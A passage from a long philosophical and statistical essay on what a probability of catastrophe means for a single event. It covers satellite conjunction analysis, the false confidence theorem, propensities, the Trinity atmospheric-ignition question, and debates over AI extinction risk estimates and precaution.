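The coupon basket avoids payment by asking the developer to choose between deploying the system and drawing one coupon from a basket of N, where one coupon would bring about the same catastrophe and each of the others would bring the same benefits as a successful deployment. If he is indifferent when N is 100,000, his credence in a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The value of money after the catastrophe doesn't matter, since both options risk the same thing. This gives the credence a meaning but is not a good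 way to measure it, because the choice is imaginary and he loses nothing by answering untruthfully. Few people could honestly say whether they would be indifferent at 100,000 coupons or at ten million.

People can still make ordinary bets on the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose one route is that a pump fails and then a valve sticks. An engineer who bets at 1 in 100 on the first, and at 1 in 1,000 on the second given the first, is committed to 1 in 100,000 for this route. If she reports 1 in 10 million for the whole catastrophe, she contradicts those bets, because the catastrophe is at least as likely as any one route to it. However, she can only bet on routes that somebody has thought of.

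Another way to assess a person's probabilities is to compare their past predictions with what happened. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of predictions calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occurred. If an expert gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of 500 unrelated equipment failures, her probabilities add up to 0.5. If five failures occurred, she was badly overconfident, because a calibrated expert would see five or more only about 0.02% of the time. A regulator would have good reason to distrust her figure for the catastrophe. A good record is much less informative, because checking figures as small as one in ten million would take tens of millions of questions, and someone who judges pumps well may judge novel disasters badly.

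Höltgen's own account of why calibration is useful doesn't cover the final catastrophe either. He proves that if predictions are calibrated within each group of events with equal stakes, a person's expected total benefit equals the total they actually receive, which gives them a practical reason to maximise expected benefit. But no other event has stakes similar to those of a final catastrophe, so it would be in a group of its own. The only calibrated prediction for that group is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and nobody can know in advance which is right.

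### Satellites that look safer when the data get worse

Satellite operators routinely compute a credence about a single event. When tracking data suggest that two objects will pass close to each other, the operator takes the predicted distance, assumes a bell-shaped error around it, and calculates the probability that the true distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius R, in which case they collide.

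Suppose the best prediction is a head-on collision, with a position error of s in each direction across the path. The peak density of the bell curve is $1/(2\pi s^2)$ and the collision zone is a disc of area $\pi R^2$. When s is much larger than R, the density hardly changes across the disc, and the probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\pi s^2}\times \pi R^2 = \frac{R^2}{2s^2}$$

If R is 10 metres and s is 1 kilometre, this gives 5 in 100,000. If the tracking is ten times worse, so that s is 10 kilometres, it gives 5 in 10 million. The operator's degree of belief in a collision has fallen by a factor of 100 only because she knows less about where the satellites are.

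Specialists call this effect "probability dilution". Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out that it would make sense if the paths themselves varied. If an operator knew that two satellites would collide, and could only fire a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, it would be best to fire it hard, because larger random movements would make a miss more likely. But a larger measurement error doesn't move either satellite, so it doesn't make a miss more likely.

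The effect matters in practice. When s is ten times R, the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the tracking data show, even if the satellites are about to collide. Errors of that size are normal, since satellites measure metres and the errors are often hundreds of metres. One NASA group treated a close pass as high risk if the computed probability exceeded 0.00044. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would catch a real head-on collision:

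| Position error s as a multiple of R | Share of head-on collisions flagged as high risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% |
| 20 | 64.8% |
| More than about 34 | 0% |

The threshold for ignoring a pass is also not the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects on a direct collision course, with R at 10 metres and s at 100 metres. In 2% of cases, the computed probability was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold. An operator who took this threshold as the chance of wrongly dismissing the collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

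### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that something similar can happen to any method that spreads belief smoothly over the possible values of an unknown quantity. For example, some false claim will receive at least 99% belief in at least 99% of data sets. The same is true for any other pair of percentages below 100%.

The proof uses a small region around the true value. The belief has a bounded density, so a small enough region will almost always receive less than 1% of it. Probabilities add up to 1, so the false claim that the true value lies outside the region receives more than 99%. This holds for any amount of data, because one can always choose a smaller region.

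Nobody cares about most claims of this kind, such as the claim that p differs from 0.000500 by at least a billionth. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, concedes that the mere existence of such claims may not be a serious concern. But people do care about the claim "no collision". It is true everywhere outside a small disc, and *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) finds that the affected claims are, roughly, those that exclude a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes.

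Balch and colleagues want a method to satisfy a stricter condition, the Martin–Liu validity criterion. A false claim should receive at least 95% belief no more than 5% of the time, at least 99% belief no more than 1% of the time, and so on. Consider the claim that p is below 0.001, which is false if p is exactly 0.001. In that case, the system still produces 2,995 clean runs about 5% of the time. A developer with a uniform prior then has 95% credence in the false claim, almost exactly as the criterion allows. A developer who put half the prior on "impossible" has 99.998% credence in it after the same runs, which the criterion allows only about 0.002% of the time. So the prior that gave the most reassuring answer about the next run also has by far the worst error rate for the strength of its conclusion.

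Balch and colleagues conclude that the frequentists, not the Bayesians, are right about the probability of a non-random event. They recommend drawing a confidence region around each satellite's predicted position and manoeuvring if the regions overlap. With 99.9% regions, this would limit the rate of collisions to 0.227%, if the error model is right. An overlap shows that the data have not ruled out a collision. Balch and colleagues suggest that an operator with several days left should usually gather more data before manoeuvring.

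### How Bayesians can reply

The satellite calculation includes a prior, although operators rarely mention it. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) note in *Space Oddity?* that the usual formula is the Bayesian answer for a prior spread evenly over an infinite plane. This prior puts almost all belief outside any circle, however large. Someone who held it would believe, before looking at any data, that the other object would pass infinitely far away, and would return to that belief if the data were poor.

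A more realistic prior prevents this. Suppose operators examine only objects that will pass within 5 kilometres, and that any point in that circle is equally likely. With R at 10 metres, the prior probability of a collision is (10/5,000)², or 4 in a million. A head-on prediction with a 1-kilometre error still gives 5 in 100,000, but one with a 10-kilometre error now gives 4.3 in a million instead of 0.5 in a million. As the data get worse, the probability falls toward the prior of 4 in a million, but not below it.

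This reply is good, but it resolves only the extreme case. Carpenter and colleagues also cut the prior off at the edge of the region that operators screen, and their calculation supports using the infinite prior as an adequate approximation. They suggest estimating a prior from past close passes, which would base what they call the "credibility of collision" on experience.

The error rates of Balch and colleagues also measure something different from a credence. Suppose there are a million passes in the 5-kilometre circle, four of them are collisions, and the tracking data are useless. An operator who gives each pass a 4 in a million probability of collision is perfectly calibrated, but if she never manoeuvres, she misses every collision. An operator who moves the satellite whenever the data leave a collision possible will move it about a million times to prevent four collisions. Neither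 has made an error of reasoning, but the first operator's 99.9996% confidence in safety sounds like a finding about the two satellites in a given pass, when she would have reported the same figure without any tracking data. A developer who reports high credence in the safety of an untested machine invites the same misunderstanding, and doesn't have a million earlier machines from which to calculate a base rate.

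### Confidence distributions

Some frequentists would keep a distribution over the unknown quantity but build it from error rates. The 2,995 clean runs give a different upper confidence bound at each confidence level. Plotting the bounds for all levels produces a curve, called a confidence distribution, that looks like a posterior but needs no prior.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, applied a confidence distribution to the satellite problem. They set the combined radius at 2.00 and the true distance at 1.99, so that the objects just collide, and simulated 100,000 data sets at each level of error. As the error grew, the Bayesian method with a flat prior assigned an increasingly high probability to no collision. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence to that false claim in only 5% of the data sets. In one example with a measured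 distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, the confidence distribution gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the Bayesian probability is just under 5%.

In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied that these guarantees cover only one-sided claims, such as "the distance is below 2". If the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution will often give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They accepted that satellite operators care only about the one-sided claim. The claim "p is below 0.001" is also one-sided, so a developer could use the method for it without facing this objection.

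*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the false confidence theorem does not apply to the satellite case, because the theorem requires a smooth spread of belief and the confidence distribution assigns positive confidence to a distance of exactly zero. For a measured distance d with error s, that confidence is $e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$. If the measured distance is zero, it is 100%, however bad the data. The confidence distribution would therefore give 100% confidence in a collision for the two satellites with a 10-kilometre error, where the usual Bayesian figure is 5 in 10 million. This is cautious as a rule for raising alarms but absurd as a degree of belief about one pass, and anyone who bet accordingly would soon be ruined.

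Hjort and Schweder (2018), in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, suggest that statisticians may have to accept several valid notions of probability. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) argues that they must either keep ordinary probabilities and limit the claims for which they guarantee reliability, or let belief in a claim and belief in its opposite add up to less than 1. Under the simplest rule of the second kind, which Balch and colleagues describe, 2,995 clean runs give 95% support to "p is below 0.001" and none to "a catastrophe is impossible" or to "p is above 0.0005". The developer keeps the guarantee against false confidence but no longer has a predictive probability for the one deployment that matters.

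## Risk as a physical chance in the single case

Many engineers would say that the risk of a deployment is a physical chance, a fact about the machine and its surroundings, rather than a method's error rate or a person's credence. On this view, "p is below 0.001" is true or false of this one deployment, just as "the bridge is under 400 metres long" is true or false of one bridge.

### Propensities

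Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this view in the 1950s. He called a probability a *propensity*, the tendency of a physical arrangement to produce a certain outcome. He had earlier thought of probabilities as frequencies in long series, but changed his mind partly because of cases like this one. Suppose somebody throws a loaded die thousands of times and gets a six a quarter of the time, but swaps in a fair die for three of the throws. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still a quarter, yet the probability of a six on each of those three throws is surely one in six. No three throws can have a frequency of one in six, so the figure must come from the die and the way it is thrown.

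*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* finds that Popper describes a propensity in some passages as producing a long-run frequency, and in others as producing the outcome of a single experiment. Only the single-experiment account helps with a catastrophe that can happen once, and several philosophers developed it. Ronald Giere declined to define propensities in simpler terms, since physicists cannot define electric charge that way either and know it by its effects. D. H. Mellor treated a propensity as a lasting property of a thing, like the fragility of a glass, so a coin keeps its bias while it lies in a drawer. David Miller attached the propensity to the complete state of the world just before the event.

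### How a known chance should guide belief

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis argued that people who think of probability as reasonable degree of belief should also accept physical chances. He gave the example of a tritium atom's chance of decaying within a year. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so that chance is about 5.5%. Physicists had to discover this figure, and they could have been wrong.

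Lewis connected chance with credence through what he called the Principal Principle. If a reasonable person knows that the chance of an event A is x, her credence C in the event should also be x, whatever other admissible evidence E she has:

$$C(A \mid \text{the chance of } A \text{ is } x, \text{ and } E) = x$$

Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on the event only through the event's chance. A reading that shows the atom has already decayed is inadmissible. The philosopher Peter Vranas imagines a crystal ball that reports chances. If it reports a 5.5% chance that the atom will decay, your credence should be 5.5%, whatever else it reports about the past or about other chances.

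The principle also justifies using p as a predictive probability, because it requires a developer who knew p to have credence p in a catastrophe on the next run.

Nobody can apply the principle in full because, as Devanesan (2023) points out in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a single-case chance in Lewis's sense depends on the complete history of the world up to that moment and a complete theory of chance. Devanesan finds a rule from Helen Beebee and David Papineau more practical. Under that rule, the right credence in an outcome is its probability relative to what the person knows about the setup.

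### Two probabilities in one sentence

If single-case chances exist, p in "95% confident that p is below 0.001" is a fact about the deployment, like the bend in a coin, and the 95% measures how well somebody knows it. This is probably how most people understand the sentence. On this reading, the sentence makes sense without a long run of deployments. Even if the machine runs once and kills everyone, it had a definite risk beforehand, and the claim that p was below 0.001 was either true or false. De Finetti could not have accepted this reading, because he treated p as a convenient fiction.

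However, the theory explains only p. The 95% still has to be a credence or the error rate of a method, and each brings its own difficulties. Also, p can have a value like 0.001 only if the catastrophe is the right kind of event.

A memory chip can lose a bit when an atom in its packaging decays and emits an alpha particle. As far as anyone knows, nothing determines in advance when the atom will decay, so the chance of a failure this year lies strictly between 0 and 1. The 95% confidence level then describes what we know about this chance, which is a real quantity that could be 0.0005 or 0.002.

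For many parts, it is harder to tell whether the chance has such a value. Devanesan discusses a population in which 3% of people will have a heart attack within ten years. If the world is deterministic, each person's own chance may be 0 or 1, even though the frequency is 3%. A factory's valves might likewise fail at a rate of one in 1,000 a year because each valve has a 0.001 chance of failing, or because one valve in 1,000 has a hidden crack and is certain to fail. In either case, someone who knows only the failure rate should have a credence of 0.001 that a given valve will fail within the year. But an X-ray can reveal a crack, and if the valves are all alike, no inspection can show which one will fail.

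**Fixed software meeting unpredictable inputs.** Suppose a flight-control program fails whenever two sensor signals arrive within the same microsecond during a turn, and at no other time. If F is the set of inputs on which it fails, the risk is

$$p = P(\text{the flight produces an input in } F)$$

and the randomness comes entirely from the flight. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, recommends dividing every probabilistic system into an object and its environment, which fits this case well. Programmers can change F, and an airline can change p without touching the code by flying in rougher weather. So it's misleading to speak of the risk of the software by itself. A proof that F is empty would make p zero in any environment.

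The input must also not be settled yet. Many philosophers hold that past events are no longer chancy, and Vranas notes that they would then have a chance of 0 or 1. If the fatal input is already in a file that the program is about to read, the chance of failure is already 1, even if nobody knows it.

**An unknown law of nature.** Suppose a new experiment will destroy the laboratory if a certain reaction releases more energy than escapes, and is harmless otherwise. Nobody knows how much energy the reaction releases, but the amount does not vary from one attempt to the next. The chance of disaster is therefore 0 or 1, and "p is below 0.001" can be true only if p is 0. Anyone who is 95% confident of it, in the sense of credence, has 95% credence that the catastrophe is impossible and 5% credence that it is certain. Her predictive probability is

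$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$$

or fifty times the limit in the sentence. The limit itself is idle here, since she must be equally confident that p is below one half and that p is below one in a trillion. To bring her predictive probability down to 0.001, she would need 99.9% credence that the catastrophe is impossible.

### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs faced a question of this kind when they considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview with John Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that Edward Teller raised the problem in 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a great deal of energy. If that energy made more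 nitrogen react, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They reasoned that the fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses it by radiation. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst. For example, they supposed at first that the reaction products leave all their energy where the reactions occur. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but it became thin only at temperatures that would have required far larger bombs than anyone was then considering.

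In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a paper prompted by a dispute over colliders, the physicist Adrian Kent calls Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's analysis convincing. He also notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and that they asked for further work. They did not estimate the risk, and Kent finds no results in their report that could be used to estimate it.

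Individual nuclear collisions are a matter of chance, but a ball of air 50 metres in radius contains about 2 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei, so the random variations almost completely cancel out and the total energy released is practically fixed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reports a later calculation for a 375-megaton explosion. Although the Livermore physicists assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than measurements suggest, the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain such a reaction.

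### Compton's three in a million

The famous number for the risk of a global catastrophe comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday magazine in 1959. According to Kent, Compton had decided to stop if that risk proved greater than three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say what Buck reported, since as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her.

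Whoever produced the figure, it can't have been the chance of ignition, because that chance was 0 or 1. The physicists calculated how far energy losses exceeded gains, which is not a probability. The large ratios that Bethe published are not probabilities either. Bethe (1946) wrote that the reactions between hydrogen and carbon that power ordinary stars are too slow to cause an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴, and that air near a bomb would be much cooler than the centre of a star. This does not mean that the risk was one in 10¹⁴. To turn such a margin into a probability, someone has to judge how likely the theory or the data are to be wrong by that much.

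"Three in a million" makes sense only as a credence. It would mean that Compton was 99.9997% sure that the bomb could not ignite the air, and gave the remaining 0.0003% to the possibility that it would. He could also have used the figure as a threshold for going ahead, but he would have needed some way to tell whether his credence, or his advisers', was above or below it.

Bethe rejected the number for the rest of his life. When Buck's story resurfaced in the 1970s, Bethe replied, according to Nautilus, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

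These two replies are not quite the same, because if ignition is not a matter of probabilities, no figure for its chance can be too large. Bethe was right that the chance was not three in a million, but this doesn't settle how confident anyone should have been before the test that it was zero. His own earlier statements left some room for doubt. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that it was "extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the atmosphere, which sounds like a credence about whether the chance is zero. In 1946 he wrote that bombs of the existing design were safe "by enormous margins", but allowed that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong on some point that mattered. In 1991 he told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time of the test.

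The Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, was much stronger evidence than a single success usually is. If the laws of physics determine whether a bomb ignites the atmosphere, one explosion that doesn't ignite it shows that the same bomb in the same air never will. The test did not settle the question for the much hotter hydrogen bomb, which physicists had to examine separately.

### Can anyone measure a single-case chance?

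A single deployment ends in catastrophe or it doesn't, and either result is compatible with any chance between 0 and 1. Critics conclude that a single-case chance can't be measured and may not be worth believing in. Vervoort stresses that scientists always verify a probability by a relative frequency, even when quantum mechanics predicts it. *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* also objects that calling probabilities propensities doesn't help explain them, because one can't say what kind of tendency a propensity is without mentioning probabilities. Giere's comparison with charge is a fair answer, since a quantity can be real and useful without a definition in simpler terms.

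The problem of measurement also has a partial answer. Devanesan describes Mauricio Suárez's view that a single-case propensity belongs to particular generating conditions and is tested by the frequency in a suitable population. A hundred tosses of one die measure the propensity for each toss because the conditions are the same. Physicists can state the chance that a given tritium atom will decay this year because all tritium atoms are alike. Similarly, engineers can sometimes work out the chance of an accident that has never happened from the failure rates of the parts involved. Patients and new machines vary far more than atoms do. The 2,995 runs measure the chance of catastrophe in the real deployment only to the extent that they reproduce its conditions.

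Critics also object that the chance may depend on how those conditions are described. Miller avoids this by including everything about the world at that moment, but then the conditions never recur and nobody can measure the chance by repetition. If the description leaves out some details, the chance is measurable but may not be the chance of *this* deployment. I doubt that any version of the theory avoids this trade-off for a unique event.

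The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that some conditional probabilities can't be propensities. If one knows the probability of a meltdown given a stuck valve, and how often each occurs, one can calculate the probability that a valve was stuck given a meltdown. The first probability could be a propensity, but the second can't be, because a meltdown has no tendency to make a valve stick earlier. Humphreys concluded that the standard rules of probability are the wrong theory of chance. An accident investigator can avoid the problem by treating the second probability as a credence about something that has already happened.

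Determinism threatens more of the theory. If the complete state of the world fixes every outcome, then on Miller's version every chance is 0 or 1, and the failure of a valve has no chance in between, just as an unknown law has none. But physicists use probabilities for the behaviour of gases even in theories whose underlying laws are deterministic. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, argues that Lewis's theory conflicts with these probabilities and should change to allow them. A theory that allows them can also assign a chance of 0.3 to an outcome of a coin toss. It need not assign such a chance to the ignition of the atmosphere, because the starting positions of coins and molecules vary from trial to trial in a stable pattern, while the reaction rate of nitrogen does not vary.

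### Attempts to unify the interpretations

Vervoort bases a single interpretation of probability on this stable pattern. He gives an event a numerical probability only if it happens, or can happen, repeatedly under similar conditions and its frequency stabilizes as the series gets longer. Older frequency theories used an infinite series, but he uses a stated precision that improves with the number of trials. Deterministic systems are the special case in which the probability is 0 or 1. Vervoort thinks consistent versions of Bayesianism fit this framework, but he would reserve "probability" for cases that meet the condition and use "likelihood" for everyday remarks about what a particular person will do.

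Höltgen's unifying account, also from 2026, instead treats probabilities as the predictions of a model. On this view, there is no need to look for a hidden quantity in the single event, but p is no longer simply a fact about the deployment.

Vervoort's condition works well for the chip and the flight-control program, because engineers can repeat their trials, at least in a laboratory. It is harder to apply to a final catastrophe. "Can happen repeatedly" must then refer to repetitions that would have been possible if the first trial had gone well, or to trials on a world whose loss wouldn't matter. For atmospheric ignition, his account supports Bethe, since the only physical probabilities available were 0 and 1. But Compton had to decide whether to go ahead without knowing which it was.

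## Arguments against giving a single risk figure at all

Bethe refused to give a probability for atmospheric ignition because he thought the answer was known. Others refuse to give one for a possible catastrophe because nobody knows the answer, and they think a figure would hide this.

### Probabilities that belong to groups

The mathematician Richard von Mises allowed probabilities only for what he called collectives, long series of similar events in which the frequency of each outcome settles towards a limit and no rule for picking trials in advance would produce a different frequency. His *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928) uses German life insurers' figures, which show that about 1.1% of insured men aged 40 died within the year. Von Mises held that the 1.1% describes the group, and that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one of the men, however much a doctor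 knows about his health.

This doesn't matter to an insurer with 10,000 such customers, because it needs to know only that about 110 of them will die. p also has a meaning for simulated runs, because a developer can produce as many of them as needed. But the real deployment is a single event, and von Mises would not give it a probability.

Appleby objects that a collective is imaginary even for a coin, because nobody will toss one forever. Suppose a coin would land heads half the time for more tosses than anyone could ever make, and a quarter of the time in all the tosses after that. Its probability of heads is a quarter by von Mises's definition, which is no use to anybody who tosses it. Appleby's main point is that people always end up applying a probability to a single case. A frequentist who will predict nothing about one toss will still bet that 10,000 tosses of a fair coin give between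 48% and 52% heads. The probability of losing is about 1 in 15,000 (Appleby's one in a million is too low), but he will make the 10,000 tosses only once, so he is betting on one event. A patient who learns that an operation causes brain damage with probability p also has to decide whether to take that risk in her own case.

Von Mises could reply that all mathematics idealises, and that perfect circles are still useful in geometry. This answers the complaint about infinity but doesn't help the patient. *Analyse klassischer und quantenmechanischer Wahrscheinlichkeitsbegriffe* (Hoffmann, 2024) repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's conditions for a good interpretation of probability, which include that people can find out its values and use them to guide their lives. Restricting probability to collectives makes the values easier to find out, but they then give no guidance about anything that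 happens once.

The economist Frank Knight drew a similar line in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), for a more practical reason. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no such group of similar decisions to count. Knight called the first situation risk and the second uncertainty. He observed that business people still estimate how likely their own judgements are to be right, and that it matters a great deal how confident they feel. But he argued that nobody can turn this kind of doubt into a fixed cost by pooling it with similar cases.

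In Knight's theory, entrepreneurs bear uncertainty in return for profit. That arrangement is harder to justify when a business could kill everyone, because the owner would keep any profit but could not compensate anyone after a catastrophe.

### Guesses as a basis for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on the figures that people have given for the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They have no objection in principle to giving a unique event a probability. A sceptic might accept such a figure if the forecaster had counted similar events or calculated it from a reliable theory. Estimates of asteroid risk have some support of both kinds. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear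 tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture.

For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither kind of support. In their view, the comparisons forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no evidence of whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

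Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The experts' median was 3%, while the median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

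Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record could not show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who matches the first except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is more accurate. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

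This claim is too strong, because their experiment hides the rare events among ordinary ones. A regulator could ask forecasters only about rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% probability and none of them happens, her estimates were probably too high, because if they were right, at least one event would happen 95% of the time. They have better grounds for doubting that skill at forecasting elections carries over to unprecedented events.

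Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive about legitimacy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a risk figure given without an explanation is such a belief. This argument is about state coercion, so it doesn't apply to a developer who decides not to launch its own system, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

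They advise governments to choose policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty also applies to this claim about restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

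The two authors have since developed the advice further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Their examples include screening synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals and power grids defend their computers. Screening might prevent a final catastrophe, but the ability to recover would not help after one. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) offers a sliding standard in place of a probability, under which a government needs a stronger justification if its measure anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

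### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, refuse to calculate because of what is at stake. A gambler can win back part of his money but cannot keep playing once he has lost all of it. If a society keeps accepting 1-in-10,000 risks of ruin because each seems reasonable, the probability of ruin reaches 50% after about 6,900 decisions and 95% after about 30,000. They add that permanent destruction is an infinite loss. Multiplying that loss by any probability above zero still gives an infinite loss, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

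They ask whether the harm would stay local or spread through a connected system, rather than how likely it is, and experts can sometimes answer their question without any probabilities. A nuclear power station could do terrible damage, but mostly nearby, so they would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power. They think genetically modified crops could spread uncontrollably and damage ecosystems everywhere, so they want severe limits on them. Where harm could be global and irreversible, whoever proposes the action would have to establish its safety with near-certainty, and a record of 2,995 clean runs falls far short of that.

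Taleb and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, start from the lack of a trustworthy risk figure, but they reach the opposite policy. They put the burden of proof on people who want to go ahead, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to stop them. That lack can't settle which policy is right, so each side needs a further argument for where it places the burden.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes expected loss useless for choosing between two risks of extinction. If an asteroid has a 1-in-10 chance of ending humanity, and a mission to deflect it has a 1-in-a-million chance of doing the same, the expected loss is infinite whether we launch or not. We should obviously launch, because the mission's risk is 100,000 times smaller, but that reason depends on comparing the two probabilities. Taleb and colleagues make such comparisons themselves, describing an increase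 in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ as "not quite worrisome", although either figure multiplied by infinity is infinite.

The argument from repetition doesn't depend on infinity, and it is much harder to dismiss. It applies to a policy of accepting the same risk again and again. A society that takes a single 1-in-10,000 risk and then stops faces only that risk. If it keeps taking risks, each half the previous one, the total never reaches 2 in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues would say that whatever makes one such risk seem reasonable will make the next seem reasonable too. That is a good reason to limit the total in advance, but keeping to the limit requires a figure for each risk.

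### The figure that a choice implies

A regulator who refuses to give a figure still has to decide whether to license the system. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a successful deployment would be good, licensing is worthwhile on average only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 10,000. By granting or withholding the licence, the regulator therefore acts as if the probability were below or above that threshold.

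Narayanan and Kapoor face this difficulty too. Most of the measures they recommend in *AI as Normal Technology* would help whatever AI turns out to be like, but they also cautiously recommend some that might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as promoting open releases of models. It would be odd to recommend these unless they thought such an AI fairly unlikely. In their 2024 essay, they even hint at a number. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That would put the limit for techno-optimists at roughly 0.015%.

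But a single choice shows only that a person's probability is above or below some threshold, and only if the person judges options by their average results. A series of choices may not fit any probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn, which suggests that they think red has less than an even chance in the unknown one. They also prefer the known urn when betting on black, which suggests that they think black has less than an even chance too. Under Savage's theory, this pattern is a mistake. Others think it is reasonable, because what these people know about the unknown urn supports a range of probabilities but no particular figure within it.

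### A range instead of a figure

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a way to calculate such a range. He imagined drawing marbles from a bag without knowing anything about its contents, not even which colours are possible. He starts with a large set of priors, where a Bayesian would ordinarily start with one, and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give that the next marble will be a particular colour.

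Lecture notes from NC State University (2022) set out the derivation. Each prior has the same effect as a record of s imaginary draws, of which a share t had the colour in question. If m out of n real draws had that colour, the probability that the next one will is

$$\frac{m + st}{n + s}$$

The user chooses s and keeps it the same for every prior, but t can be anything from 0 to 1. The probability therefore ranges from m/(n + s) to (m + s)/(n + s). The software guide *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* works through Walley's own example, in which one of six marbles is red. Simulated deployments can take the place of marbles:

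| Evidence | Range with s = 1 | Range with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| One red marble in six draws | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 2,995 runs without a catastrophe | 0 to 0.00033 | 0 to 0.00067 |
| 2,995 clean runs, then a catastrophe | 0.00033 to 0.00067 | 0.00033 to 0.0010 |

With s = 2, the upper figure of 0.00067 comes from adding two imaginary runs to the record, both ending in catastrophe. The range includes the answers from the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and the prior with half its credence on "impossible". It does not include every possible opinion, since an engineer who was certain from the start that p is 0.001 would still give that figure.

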